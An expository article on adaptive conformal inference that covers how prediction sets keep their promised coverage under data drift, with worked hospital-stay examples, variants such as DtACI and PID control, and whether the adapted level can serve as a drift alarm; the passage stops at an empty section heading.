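# Adaptive conformal inference: restoring coverage while hiding drift

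## Prediction sets, coverage and drift

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a predictive model's single answer with a set of answers, sized so that the true one falls inside at a rate the operator chooses, commonly 90%. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues developed it from the late 1990s, and it works with any model, from a linear regression to a neural network. The method assumes that new cases resemble old ones. When patients, markets or habits change, that assumption fails, and the sets may miss the true answer more often than the rate the operator chose allows. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which widens or narrows the sets after each observed outcome so that the long-run rate returns to its target. However, the rate can then stay at 90% while the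 model gets steadily worse, and people who watch only the rate will not notice.

### From a model to a prediction set

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which dates from 2002. It is still spreading to new fields. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026), for example, applies it to radiotherapy planning. The operator needs a trained model and a calibration set of past cases with known outcomes that were not used in training.

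Each calibration case gets a nonconformity score, a number that is larger the worse an answer fits the model's prediction. If the model predicts a quantity, the usual score is the absolute error. If it predicts a diagnosis, the score can be minus the probability the model gives to the diagnosis being scored, so that unlikely diagnoses score higher. The operator then picks a target miss rate α, sorts the n calibration scores, and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up. For a new case, the prediction set consists of every candidate answer that scores at or below the threshold.

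Suppose a model predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital, and that its absolute errors on 20 past patients, in order, were

0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.3, 2.8, 3.1, 3.6, 5.2.

With α = 0.1 the rule gives 21 × 0.9 = 18.9, which rounds up to 19, and the 19th smallest error is 3.6 days. If the model predicts a stay of 6 days for a new patient, the prediction set is the interval from 2.4 to 9.6 days. A stay of 10 days falls outside this interval and counts as a miss.

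Guaranteeing higher coverage requires a wider interval. At α = 0.05 the threshold is the 20th error, 5.2 days, and the interval runs from 0.8 to 11.2 days. Below α = 1/21, or about 0.048, the rule requires a 21st score, which does not exist. The threshold is then infinite, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) explains, and the prediction set is valid but useless because it contains every possible answer.

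Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method. Using the absolute error as the score gives every patient an interval of the same width. Dividing that error by an estimate of how noisy similar cases are gives narrow intervals for simple cases and wide ones for hard cases.

### What the guarantee covers

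For a new case with inputs X and outcome Y, and a prediction set C(X), the coverage guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their prediction sets, and the guarantee is that coverage will be at least 90% when α = 0.1. This holds for calibration sets of any size and whatever the shape of the data's distribution, as long as the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Formally, shuffling the calibration cases and the new case leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one fixed population satisfy this.

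The proof uses the assumption in only one step. Adding the new patient's score to the 20 calibration scores makes 21. If the order of the patients carries no information, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from smallest to largest. A miss happens only when the new score is larger than the 19th smallest calibration score, which ranks it 20th or 21st. The chance of that is 2/21, or 9.5%, so coverage is 19/21, or 90.5%. When no two scores tie, the general formula for coverage is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which never exceeds the target by more than 1/(n+1). The same count explains why the rule uses n+1. The 18th smallest calibration score is large enough for 90% of the calibration patients, but a new patient's score would fall within it only 18 times in 21, or about 86% of the time.

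This argument holds even if the model predicts badly. A model that predicted a six-day stay for every patient would also reach 90.5% coverage, with a much larger threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a poor fit leads to large sets, possibly infinite ones. Reaching the target coverage is therefore no evidence that a model predicts well, but the size of its sets does reflect its quality.

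The guarantee is also an average, taken partly over calibration sets, so coverage with any particular set may be higher or lower. With 20 independent calibration cases, there is about a 7% chance that the threshold will be too low to cover even 80% of future patients. (This is the chance that at least 19 of the 20 scores fall in the lowest 80% of all scores.) Larger calibration sets reduce this risk.

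Coverage is also averaged over patients. Suppose four patients in five have routine stays, and the intervals cover 95% of them. The rest develop complications, and the intervals cover 70% of them. Overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. The operator has kept the promise of 90% coverage, but patients with complications get much less than it seems to offer them.

### Kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the data or in how outcomes depend on inputs. The ranking argument fails under drift because a new score is no longer equally likely to have any rank among the old ones. It is useful to distinguish three kinds of drift.

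In covariate shift, the mix of patients changes while the relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same. If complications came to affect half of all patients in the hospital-stay example, coverage within each group would not change, but overall coverage would fall to 82.5%. Differences on this scale are common. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, in which the mean age of patients at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56. The patient mix changes abruptly when a model is moved between such centres, and it can also change over the years at a single centre.

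In label shift, called prevalence shift in medical writing, the outcome becomes more or less common, but patients who have it look the same as before, and so do patients who don't. In US veterans' hospitals, the incidence of kidney injury acquired during a stay fell from 7.7% to 6.2% between 2003 and 2012. According to Van Calster and colleagues, models built on the 2003 admissions increasingly overestimated the risk over those years but ranked patients about as well as before.

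In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcome changes, so patients with the same recorded inputs now have a different risk. This happened with EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Over some 317,000 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Predicted risk rose because patients were getting older and sicker by the model's inputs. The model still ranked patients well by risk, so a change in the mix of patients can hardly explain the growing gap between predicted and actual mortality, but better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare can. A model may also cause concept drift, since doctors who act on a high predicted risk may prevent the event.

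Real cases usually involve more than one kind of drift. The patient population in the kidney study also grew older, and more patients had cancer or diabetes. In the ovarian study, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere. The terms are also used loosely. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* gives the problems with hospital census models during COVID-19 as an example of concept drift, though much of what it describes is a change in who came to hospital.

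Staff also cannot reliably guess which changes will matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that, in the hospitals it covers, switching to a more sensitive troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, produced no detectable shift in the data, but a change in the number of D-dimer tests, which help to find blood clots, did produce one.

Drift can be slow, as with EuroSCORE, or abrupt. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests a changed mix of patients as one possible cause.

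An operator who knows exactly how the population has changed can correct for the change directly. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the coverage guarantee survives covariate or label shift if each calibration case is weighted in proportion to how much more common such cases have become. A hospital that discovers a shift halfway through the winter rarely has those weights. Other methods do not need them and instead adjust in response to misses as they occur.

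### When outcomes arrive

A miss is an outcome that falls outside its prediction set, so the operator can count it only once the outcome is known. Gibbs and Candès work in an online setting, where the operator sees each outcome before issuing the next set. This suits their example of daily stock-market volatility, because each day's volatility is known by the following day.

In medicine, outcomes often take longer to arrive. Each week, the US Veterans Health Administration predicts the chance that each of more than five million veterans in primary care will die or enter hospital within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, paired scores from December with outcomes from the following March. By the time the outcomes for one week's scores are fully known, about a dozen more rounds of scores have gone out.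 Any method that adjusts to its own misses would be responding in March to patients scored in December. In other settings, outcomes become known only for some patients, or an expert must be paid to determine them.

While they wait for outcomes, operators can monitor other signals. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI, lists shifts in the predicted risks, in the model's confidence and in the inputs. These shifts can give early warning that the patient population is changing. They are much less useful for detecting concept drift, because the relationship between inputs and outcomes can change while the inputs and predictions look the same as before.

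### Post-market monitoring

In post-market monitoring, manufacturers, hospitals and regulators watch a product in use for faults that testing before approval did not show. For medical devices in the United States, much of this monitoring relies on reports of single incidents. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which collects the reports in a public database. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, studied 943 such reports on devices with AI functions and concluded that the system suits these products badly, because some faults in a model's predictions can't be seen in any single case. For example, a model that gives a patient an 80% chance of a disease may be working correctly even if that patient turns out healthy. But if it gives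 100 patients an 80% chance each and only 30 have the disease, its predictions are plainly wrong.

Kolla and colleagues found that among patients the veterans' score flagged as high-risk, the share who later died or entered hospital fell from 18.3% to 14.3% over about four years. They estimated that false positives rose by 18,288. Detecting this change took millions of records. A coverage rate is also calculated across many patients, so it is a natural measure to monitor for drift. An automatic correction that holds the rate steady is therefore a serious concern, because it can hide that drift.

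### Two jobs and five views

If a reorganisation of the wards increased all 20 errors in the hospital example by half, only 16 would fall within the old threshold of 3.6 days, and coverage would be 80%. Raising the threshold to 5.4 days would restore the promised coverage, but the interval for the patient with a predicted stay of 6 days would then run from 0.6 to 11.4 days. The bed manager would be working with a much worse forecast, even though coverage would look the same as before the reorganisation.

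Drift therefore creates two jobs. One is to keep the promise to the user, so that sets with a 90% label still contain the truth 90% of the time. The other is to tell someone that the model or its data have changed, so that they can find out why and decide whether to go on using it. There are five views of how to do these jobs, and of whether a single mechanism can do both:

- Correct continuously: the user relies on a stated miss rate, and a method such as ACI can keep to it in the long run without anyone having to diagnose the drift.
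- Read the correction as an alarm: ACI has to move its adapted level (the miss rate it sets for the calibration scores) to bring the real miss rate back to target, so the path of that level is itself a record of drift that someone should watch.
- Run a separate alarm on a frozen reference: a system that keeps adapting covers its own tracks, so the operator should keep an unchanged model, threshold or calibration set and compare new data with that.
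- Detect a change and then recalibrate afresh: the operator should leave the threshold alone until a test finds a change, then drop the outdated cases and set it again from recent ones.
- Change the model only under an approved plan: an adjustment to a deployed medical model is a change to a product that patients depend on, so the manufacturer should make only the kinds of change that a regulator has agreed to beforehand, and should report them.

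## The case for correcting coverage continuously

The bed manager in the hospital example has to plan for tomorrow whatever is happening to the model. Suppose she reserves enough beds to cover any stay that falls inside the 90% interval. If coverage slips to 80%, she will run short twice as often as she planned until someone notices the problem, finds its cause and repairs the model, which may take months.

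The argument for continuous correction is that the bed manager should not have to wait for the model to be repaired. Drift is normal in any system that runs for years, and nobody knows beforehand what form it will take. Repairing the model requires a diagnosis, whereas ACI requires only a record of which intervals missed. Staff can widen the intervals tonight and look for the cause next week. The argument is strongest where people act on the stated coverage rate, as the bed manager does. A doctor who reads only the predicted six days gains nothing from a correction to the interval's width.

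### How the update works

ACI adds one number to split conformal prediction, the adapted level α_t, which usually starts at the target α. For each new case, the operator sets the threshold in the ordinary way but with α_t in place of α, issues the prediction set and waits for the outcome. A miss gives err_t = 1, and a covered outcome gives err_t = 0. The next level is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

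where γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès use α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With these values a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which tends to make the next set larger, and a covered outcome raises it by 0.0005. One miss cancels nine covered outcomes, so the level holds steady only if one outcome in ten is a miss.

In the hospital example, two misses in a row take the level from 0.1 to 0.091. The rule then gives 21 × 0.909 = 19.1, which rounds up to 20, so the threshold moves from the 19th calibration error (3.6 days) to the 20th (5.2 days). The reorganisation increased all errors by half and cut coverage to 80%. If staff learn each patient's length of stay before they make the next prediction, the level then drifts down by an average of 0.0005 per patient, and the threshold moves to 5.2 days after 10 to 18 patients, on average. Of the 20 enlarged errors, 18 are smaller than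 that, so coverage returns to 90% and the downward drift ends, although nobody has told the system about the reorganisation.

A variant, the threshold form, does without the calibration set and moves the threshold q_t directly:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(err_t − α).

If the step size η is half a day, each miss adds 0.45 days to the threshold and each covered outcome subtracts 0.05. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, show that ACI is this same rule applied to each score's rank among past scores. With ranks, one step size makes sense for days, dollars or votes. When the rule adjusts the threshold directly, a sensible step depends on the scale of the scores, and Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set it to a tenth of the largest recent score.

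### Why the miss rate returns to its target

The proof has two steps. The first shows that the level never goes far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the prediction set contains every possible answer, so a miss is impossible and the next update must raise the level. If it rises above 1, the set is empty, so a miss is certain and the next update must lower the level. A single update moves the level by less than γ, so it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

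The second step adds up all the updates from the first outcome to the T-th. Each update starts from the level at which the last one ended, so the intermediate levels cancel and leave

(average of err_t) − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

The left side is the gap between the actual miss rate and the target. On the right, the numerator can never exceed a fixed size, while the denominator grows with every outcome, so the gap shrinks towards zero. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the level starts at 0.1 and can end no higher than 1.005. The numerator is therefore at most 0.905 in size, and the gap is at most 0.905/(0.005T), or 181/T. Gibbs and Candès's bound thus guarantees a gap of no more than one percentage point only after 18,100 outcomes, or about 70 years of daily stock prices.

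That figure makes the guarantee look worse than it is for someone who mainly fears misses. The level has a long way to rise from 0.1 but only 0.105 to fall, so the same equation limits the excess of misses to 21/T. Counted from the start, ACI can never run more than 21 misses over its allowance of one in ten, and the miss rate can be no more than a point too high after 2,100 outcomes. The figure of 18,100 applies to the opposite error, sets that cover too often because they are needlessly large. (Over a later stretch the excess of misses can be greater than 21, because the level may have climbed during an easy period and has further to come down.)

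The proof assumes nothing about how the data arise. It doesn't require exchangeability or limit how fast or how often conditions change, and the bound would hold even if an adversary chose each outcome to make the prediction sets miss. The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the model either, so even useless sets can satisfy the bound. Because the bound applies to an average over time, a hospital's prediction sets could miss the true outcome for every patient for two weeks and still be well within it.

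Gibbs and Candès argue that the bound can hardly be improved without further assumptions. They work out how ACI behaves on average when one fixed level α* would be correct throughout. After many outcomes, the gap is then close to |α_1 − α*|/(γT), which has the same form as the bound. This gap reflects the time the level takes to move from a poor starting value to the right one.

### Stock prices and election night

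To test the method, Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of individual stocks, measured as the square of the day's relative price change. Each day they refitted GARCH, a standard volatility model, to the last 1,250 trading days, or about five years. The score was the model's error divided by its prediction, and the threshold came from the last 1,250 scores. One version used ACI, and the other kept the level fixed at 0.1. Both refitted the model and updated the calibration scores, so the comparison isolates the effect of adjusting the level in response to misses.

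They then computed local coverage, the share of outcomes covered in a 500-day window centred on each day. If each outcome independently had a 10% chance of being missed, this share would typically differ from 90% by a little over one percentage point. ACI's local coverage stayed within the range expected from chance, while local coverage with the fixed level varied much more. For Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, the fixed version failed badly during the 2008 financial crisis, while ACI stayed close to its target.

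Gibbs and Candès examined 12 stocks and chose four for their main comparison because the fixed method clearly failed on them. The comparison therefore shows what ACI can do when a fixed level fails, but gives little evidence of how often that happens. ACI also did well on the other eight stocks. Measuring coverage over a 500-day window can hide short runs of misses, since 20 in a row would lower the measured coverage by less than four percentage points.

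ACI's local coverage swung much more widely when Gibbs and Candès used the raw error as the score, without dividing it by the predicted volatility. Raw errors grow and shrink with the market, so the correct level keeps changing and ACI has to keep adjusting. A larger step size only partly helped.

Their second experiment recreated the *Washington Post*'s forecasts of county vote totals on the night of the 2020 US presidential election. They fed in about 3,000 counties by time zone, from east to west. With a fixed level, coverage dropped sharply when the results moved from one time zone to the next, while ACI kept it at about 90%. This example supports the bed manager's argument well, because the data arrive over one night and readers would no longer need the forecasts by the time anyone had diagnosed the drift.

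### Choosing the step size

Suppose drift raises the miss rate to a steady 30%. With γ = 0.005, the level falls by an average of 0.001 per outcome, so it takes 50 outcomes to get from 0.1 to 0.05. With γ = 0.05, it takes five. But at that step size a single miss lowers the level by 0.045, and on stable data the sets will keep growing and shrinking needlessly.

Gibbs and Candès make this trade-off precise for data that switch between hidden states, with a fixed model and calibration set. Let D be the average distance that the correct level moves from one time to the next, and let L measure how steeply the chance of a miss responds to the level (L = 1 in the ideal case). The average squared gap between the actual chance of a miss and α is then at most

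L(1 + γ)D/γ + Lγ/2.

The first term is the error from lagging behind the drift, which falls as γ grows, and the second is the error from reacting to chance, which rises with γ. Their sum is smallest at γ = √(2D). By this formula, a step size of 0.005 suits an environment where the correct level moves by only about 0.0000125 at a time. Even there, with L = 1, the bound permits a typical gap of seven percentage points at any given moment. The formula is also hard to apply in practice, because an operator who faces unknown drift does not know D.

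Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, use the data to choose the step size. Their method, dynamically-tuned ACI (DtACI), runs eight copies of ACI side by side, with step sizes that double from 0.001 to 0.128. After each outcome, it works out the highest level at which the set would still have contained the answer, and penalises each copy in proportion to its distance from that level. With α = 0.1, the penalty per unit of distance is nine times as heavy for a copy whose set was too small as for one whose set was too large. Copies with low recent penalties get more weight, and the method uses the weighted average of the copies' levels. Every copy also gets a small amount of weight at each step, so a step size that has done badly for years can quickly regain influence.

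In a simulation where the shifts went from small to large and back to small, DtACI changed its step size promptly. AgACI, an earlier method that gives old and recent performance similar weight, was slow to raise its step size and never lowered it again. On stable data, DtACI did slightly worse than competing methods. It also loses plain ACI's guarantee that the long-run miss rate reaches the target, unless two of its settings shrink to zero over time, which would make it slower to react. Gibbs and Candès recommend keeping these settings constant and accepting a bias, which was negligible in the examples they tried.

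In the same paper, Gibbs and Candès answer an objection that Osbert Bastani and colleagues raised in 2022, that ACI may reach 90% coverage only because it alternates between sets that are too large and sets that are too small, so that its errors cancel. If so, there should be too few misses on days with a low level and too many on days with a high level. Gibbs and Candès grouped the days by level for Nvidia, AMD, BlackBerry and Fannie Mae and found a miss rate close to 10% in most groups. DtACI therefore seems to have followed the correct level on these four stocks, but no theorem extends this result to other price series.

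### Anticipating errors and slowing down

Plain ACI reacts only after the event. If a model errs more every evening, ACI will widen the sets each night and narrow them again by the next afternoon. Angelopoulos and colleagues address this by borrowing from PID controllers, which hold an oven's temperature or a car's speed at a set value. A PID controller responds to the current error, the accumulated error and the error's trend. The threshold form of ACI already supplies the first response. For the second, they add a term that grows steeply as the accumulated excess of misses approaches a limit, which secures long-run coverage even for scores with no upper bound. For the third, they add a "scorecaster", a second model that predicts the size of the next score.

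Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the full method on four-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, made by the ensemble model that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used in its official communications. During the winter wave of 2020–21, the ensemble's 80% intervals missed in eight weeks out of ten, while the corrected intervals missed in three. The ensemble's component models mostly ignored links between states, but the scorecaster had data from all 50, so it could learn from mistakes in other states and adjust the forecasts for California. They warn that a scorecaster can do harm where the errors have no pattern left to predict, because it only adds noise and makes the sets larger.

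A constant step also causes a problem when the data are not drifting. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove that with a constant step the threshold form never settles, even on independent draws from one population. Sooner or later chance produces a long run of misses or of covered outcomes, and the rule then issues sets that cover everything or nothing. They propose shrinking the step over time, for example in proportion to 1/t^0.6. On stable data the threshold then converges to the correct value and each set has close to 90% coverage, whereas a constant step achieves this only on average. They also found steadier behaviour in tests on Australian electricity demand and a large collection of images.

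A decaying step gives a much weaker guarantee when the data drift. For scores between 0 and 1, a constant step of 0.05 guarantees that average coverage is within one percentage point of the target after 2,100 outcomes. With a step of 1/t^0.6, the same guarantee takes about 566,000. By the 10,000th outcome that step has fallen to 0.004, so the threshold responds slowly to new drift. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore allow the operator to reset the step to a larger value after a suspected shift, and they show that the long-run guarantee survives if resets are rare enough. But someone then has to detect the shift, which continuous correction was supposed to make unnecessary.

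### Recomputing old errors

All these methods change how far the level or threshold moves. Jun and Ohn (2026), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, change the calibration scores instead. Many systems relearn their model as data arrive but keep the errors that earlier versions made. After an abrupt change, those errors describe a model no longer in use. Whenever a new outcome arrives, Jun and Ohn recompute every error in a window of the last 250 cases, as if the current model had predicted each case without having seen its outcome. ACI or one of its successors still sets the level, so the long-run guarantees still hold.

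The naive way to do this is to refit the model hundreds of times per outcome, which took 2.9 seconds in their tests. For some models, such as kernel ridge regression, a formula gives the same errors without refitting and cuts the time to 1.4 milliseconds.

In one simulation, the relationship between inputs and outcome changed abruptly after 250 of 1,000 steps. Ordinary ACI with kernel ridge regression covered 95.5% of outcomes, with intervals 4.13 units wide on average. With recomputed errors, coverage was 90.5% and the intervals were 30% narrower. The ordinary method's intervals were too wide because it kept using large errors from around the time of the change long after the model had relearned. Jun and Ohn define recovery time as the number of steps coverage takes to return to its target after a shift, and their plots show that it is clearly shorter with recomputed errors. For example,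 on AIG's share price around September 2008, coverage fell sharply and recovered gradually under the older methods but hardly changed with recomputed errors.

Jun and Ohn's improved method works with fewer models than ACI because it needs a model that keeps relearning and has the right kind of formula. ACI can be added to any model, including one that a hospital has bought and cannot inspect.

### A robot that cannot wait for a person

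A robot may need corrections faster than any person could make them. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses ACI to protect a robot from errors in its world model, a learned simulator that predicts the robot's next state in compressed form. A safety filter uses these predictions to override actions that would end in failure. If the world model is wrong, the filter may approve a dangerous action with full confidence. In one simulation, a car crossed a slippery patch that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as the world model predicted. An existing filter, which checked for disagreement among several copies of the model, missed the error because the copies agreed on a wrong prediction, and the car crashed.

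Cao and Bansal use the distance between the predicted and the observed state as the score. ACI turns recent scores into a radius around the next prediction, and the filter judges the planned action by the most dangerous state within that radius. With a target miss rate of 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, five misses in a row lower the level from 0.2 to zero and raise the radius to its maximum. Their robot arm makes 15 decisions a second, so this takes a third of a second.

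On the real arm, the task was to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded attempts, half of them failures, and counted how many failures each filter prevented. When the world model received outdated camera images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best rival. Replays show little about how a robot carries on after an intervention, though. In simulation, one rival had fewer failures than their filter when the world model did not match its surroundings, but it often stalled and left the task unfinished.

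Cao and Bansal cap the radius partly to keep the robot from stalling, which is its equivalent of a uselessly wide interval. The cap weakens the long-run guarantee. With the settings used on the real arm, up to 45% of states may fall outside the radius, compared with 20% under uncapped ACI. Even this guarantee holds with only 75% confidence, and only if new runs resemble the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal say the method offers no formal guarantee of safety. Still, it acts within a fraction of a second on evidence that the rival filters overlooked, which no engineer could do by hand.

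### When outcomes arrive late

The robot learns the outcome of each prediction almost at once. Gibbs and Candès left open in 2021 how to handle settings where outcomes arrive more slowly. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) addresses this question, starting from the fact that the update can use only outcomes that have already arrived.

Suppose a clinic issues one prediction set a day and learns each outcome 90 days later, and drift raises the miss rate from 10% to 30%. For the first 90 days, the level does not respond because the outcomes now arriving date from before the drift. Patients get sets that are too small, and about 27 sets miss instead of the expected nine. Over the next 90 days, those misses arrive and, with γ = 0.005, lower the level by about 0.001 a day, from 0.1 to roughly 0.01. If 0.05 would have been low enough, patients end up with sets that are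 too large.

The long-run guarantee still holds when outcomes arrive late, but in a weaker form. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves this for a closely related method that updates the level whenever an outcome arrives, up to D rounds late. The level can overshoot its normal range by D times as much, because once it has fallen below zero, new sets cannot miss, but up to D earlier sets can still turn out to have missed and push it lower. For the clinic, the largest possible excess of misses among the outcomes received rises from 21 to about 100.

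An alternative is to run several copies of the method in turn, so that each copy receives the outcome for its last set before it issues another. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) proposes this for its own algorithm and shows that the original guarantee holds for every copy. With ACI, the clinic would have 90 separate levels, each updated about four times a year.

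## The case for reading the adapted level as a drift alarm

When the data drift, ACI can keep coverage at 90% only by moving its adapted level away from 0.1, so the distance the level has moved shows how much correction the data have needed. Similarly, an oven with a worn door seal can still hold 180 degrees if its controller supplies more power, and the fault then shows in the electricity use but not in the temperature. On this view, a hospital that runs ACI already has a drift alarm, and someone only has to watch it. The level requires no extra computation and no outcomes beyond those ACI already uses.

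### What the level estimates

Each level produces a threshold, and each threshold gives the next case some chance of a miss. Gibbs and Candès define the correct level, α*, as the highest level at which that chance is no more than the target α. With a large calibration set and a target of 10%, α* is the share of calibration scores above the threshold that would cover 90% of new cases. If new cases resemble old ones, that share is 10%. If the model's errors have grown, the threshold has to be higher, so fewer calibration scores lie above it and α* is lower.

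Nobody can observe α* directly, but α_t is a running estimate of it. Gibbs and Candès checked how good the estimate is in simulations where they knew the true α*. They moved the average outcome smoothly in one simulation and abruptly in another, but always took thresholds from the same distribution. The level chosen by DtACI, their version with a self-tuning step size, followed α* closely in both. However, their curves are averages over 100 runs, which removes most of the noise, and a hospital has only one run.

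### A running count of misses

The sum that proves ACI's long-run guarantee also explains what its level records. After T outcomes,

α_1 − α_{T+1} = γ × (number of misses − αT).

The level has therefore fallen by γ times the number of misses beyond what the target rate allows. With γ = 0.005, a fall from 0.1 to 0.07 means six more misses than one in ten.

Factories have long used a similar count, the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) control chart, to notice small shifts in a process. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the usual formula for upward shifts,

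S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − μ_0 − k),

where x_i is the latest measurement, μ_0 is its normal average and k is a small allowance. The chart signals when S_i exceeds a limit h. If x_i is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and μ_0 is the target miss rate, this is the same sum as ACI's, apart from the allowance and the floor at zero.

An ordinary chart needs the allowance and the floor because a plain sum wanders even without drift. At a fixed threshold with a true miss rate of 10%, the count of excess misses will typically be about 30 away from zero after 10,000 outcomes, and that distance tends to grow with more outcomes. ACI needs neither, because each excess miss makes further misses less likely, which pulls the count back. The same feedback limits the count under drift. With ACI the count stops growing once the sets are large enough, while on an ordinary chart it keeps growing until someone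 repairs the process.

*The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) shows that, for the threshold form, if every score jumps by δ, the number of extra misses settles at a value within 1 of δ/η. In simulations with η = 0.05 and a jump of 1, it was exactly 20 in all 50 runs. Such results hold only approximately for ACI's own update, which moves a level rather than a threshold.

### When errors grow by half

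Suppose the model's errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the calibration scores are their absolute values. At a level of 0.1, the threshold is 1.645. If all errors then grow by half, a new error exceeds the old threshold whenever its original size would have exceeded 1.645/1.5 = 1.097, which has a 27% chance of happening.

Covering 90% of the new cases requires a threshold of 1.5 × 1.645 = 2.467, so the intervals must be 50% wider. Only 1.4% of the calibration scores lie above 2.467, so α* is 0.014. A calibration set of fewer than 73 cases has no finite threshold at that level. With γ = 0.005, ACI needs about 17 excess misses to move from 0.1 to 0.014. Ignoring chance, the level reaches 0.05 after nearly 80 outcomes and 0.02 after nearly 200. Coverage is then close to 90% again, and the level stays low as long as the errors stay large.

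The same calculation for other changes shows a weakness of the level as a gauge:

| Size of errors after the change | Miss rate at the old threshold | Correct level α* |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.1% | 0.41 |
| Unchanged | 10% | 0.10 |
| A quarter larger | 19% | 0.04 |
| Half as large again | 27% | 0.014 |
| Twice as large | 41% | 0.001 |
| Three times as large | 58% | below 0.000001 |

The level can fall by only 0.1, and a moderate deterioration uses up most of that. A level near zero shows that something is badly wrong, but not whether errors have doubled or tripled. The threshold is a better guide to the size of the change, because it is in the units of the scores and would double or triple with them.

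### How far the level wanders without drift

To use the level as an alarm, the operator needs to know how much it moves when nothing has changed. On stable data with a large calibration set, a prediction set issued at level α_t misses with probability α_t. If the level is 0.02 too low, misses are two percentage points too rare, and with γ = 0.005 the next update raises the level by 0.005 × 0.02 on average. Each outcome removes about 1/200 of any displacement, so 37% of it remains after 200 outcomes, or 1/γ.

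Meanwhile, each outcome adds noise with a standard deviation of γ√(α(1−α)), or 0.0015. The pull and the noise balance when the variance v of the level satisfies

v = (1 − γ)²v + γ²α(1 − α),

which gives v ≈ γα(1 − α)/2. Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, prove the same formula for small step sizes. With γ = 0.005 the standard deviation is 0.015, which corresponds to only three misses, however long the system has been running.

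A simple alarm rule is for the operator to set limits three standard deviations either side of the target, at 0.055 and 0.145, and investigate when the level crosses one of them. Starting from 0.1, the level reaches the lower limit after nine excess misses. It would cross that limit roughly once in 20,000 outcomes on stable data, but after about 70 in the worked example. Crossing the upper limit suggests that cases have become easier or the model better, which is also worth investigating.

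The alarm is slow to switch off. If the errors suddenly returned to their old size, the level would take about 130 outcomes to rise from 0.014 back above the lower line, and the sets would be too large in the meantime.

The step size also affects both the alarm and the correction of the intervals. With γ = 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.047 and the lower line falls below zero, which makes it useless. With γ = 0.0005, the standard deviation is less than 0.005, so the level can show much smaller shifts, but the alarm takes about 175 outcomes to go off in the example. The correction is also ten times slower than with γ = 0.005, so patients would get intervals that are too narrow for well over a thousand outcomes. DtACI makes the lines even harder to draw, because the width of the band changes whenever the method changes its step size.

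### Time spent at zero

On stable data with γ = 0.005, an adapted level of zero is more than six standard deviations from the target, so even one of the all-inclusive sets that ACI issues once the level gets that low is strong evidence of drift. In the worked example, the level settles around 0.014, and four misses in quick succession would push it below zero.

The extreme case shows why this second signal is worth having. Suppose drift is so severe that every new score is larger than every calibration score, so any finite set misses. Whenever the level is above zero, ACI issues a finite set, misses, and lowers the level by 0.0045. It then issues sets that contain everything until nine covered outcomes have raised the level by the same amount. Coverage would be 90%, as promised, but every set would be either useless or wrong, and the level would be at or below zero 90% of the time.

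The signal fails if the step size is large. Zaffran and colleagues point out that for some step sizes the level can drop to zero frequently. With γ = 0.05, zero is only about two standard deviations from the target. Software can also remove the signal. The R package *AdaptiveConformal* (Susmann, Chambaz and Josse, 2024) uses the largest past score where ACI would use an infinite threshold, because infinite intervals are impractical. Its users would have to count how often the threshold equals the largest past score instead. The threshold form also lacks the signal because, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note, it does not return infinite sets after a run of misses.

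### Why rolling coverage is a worse signal

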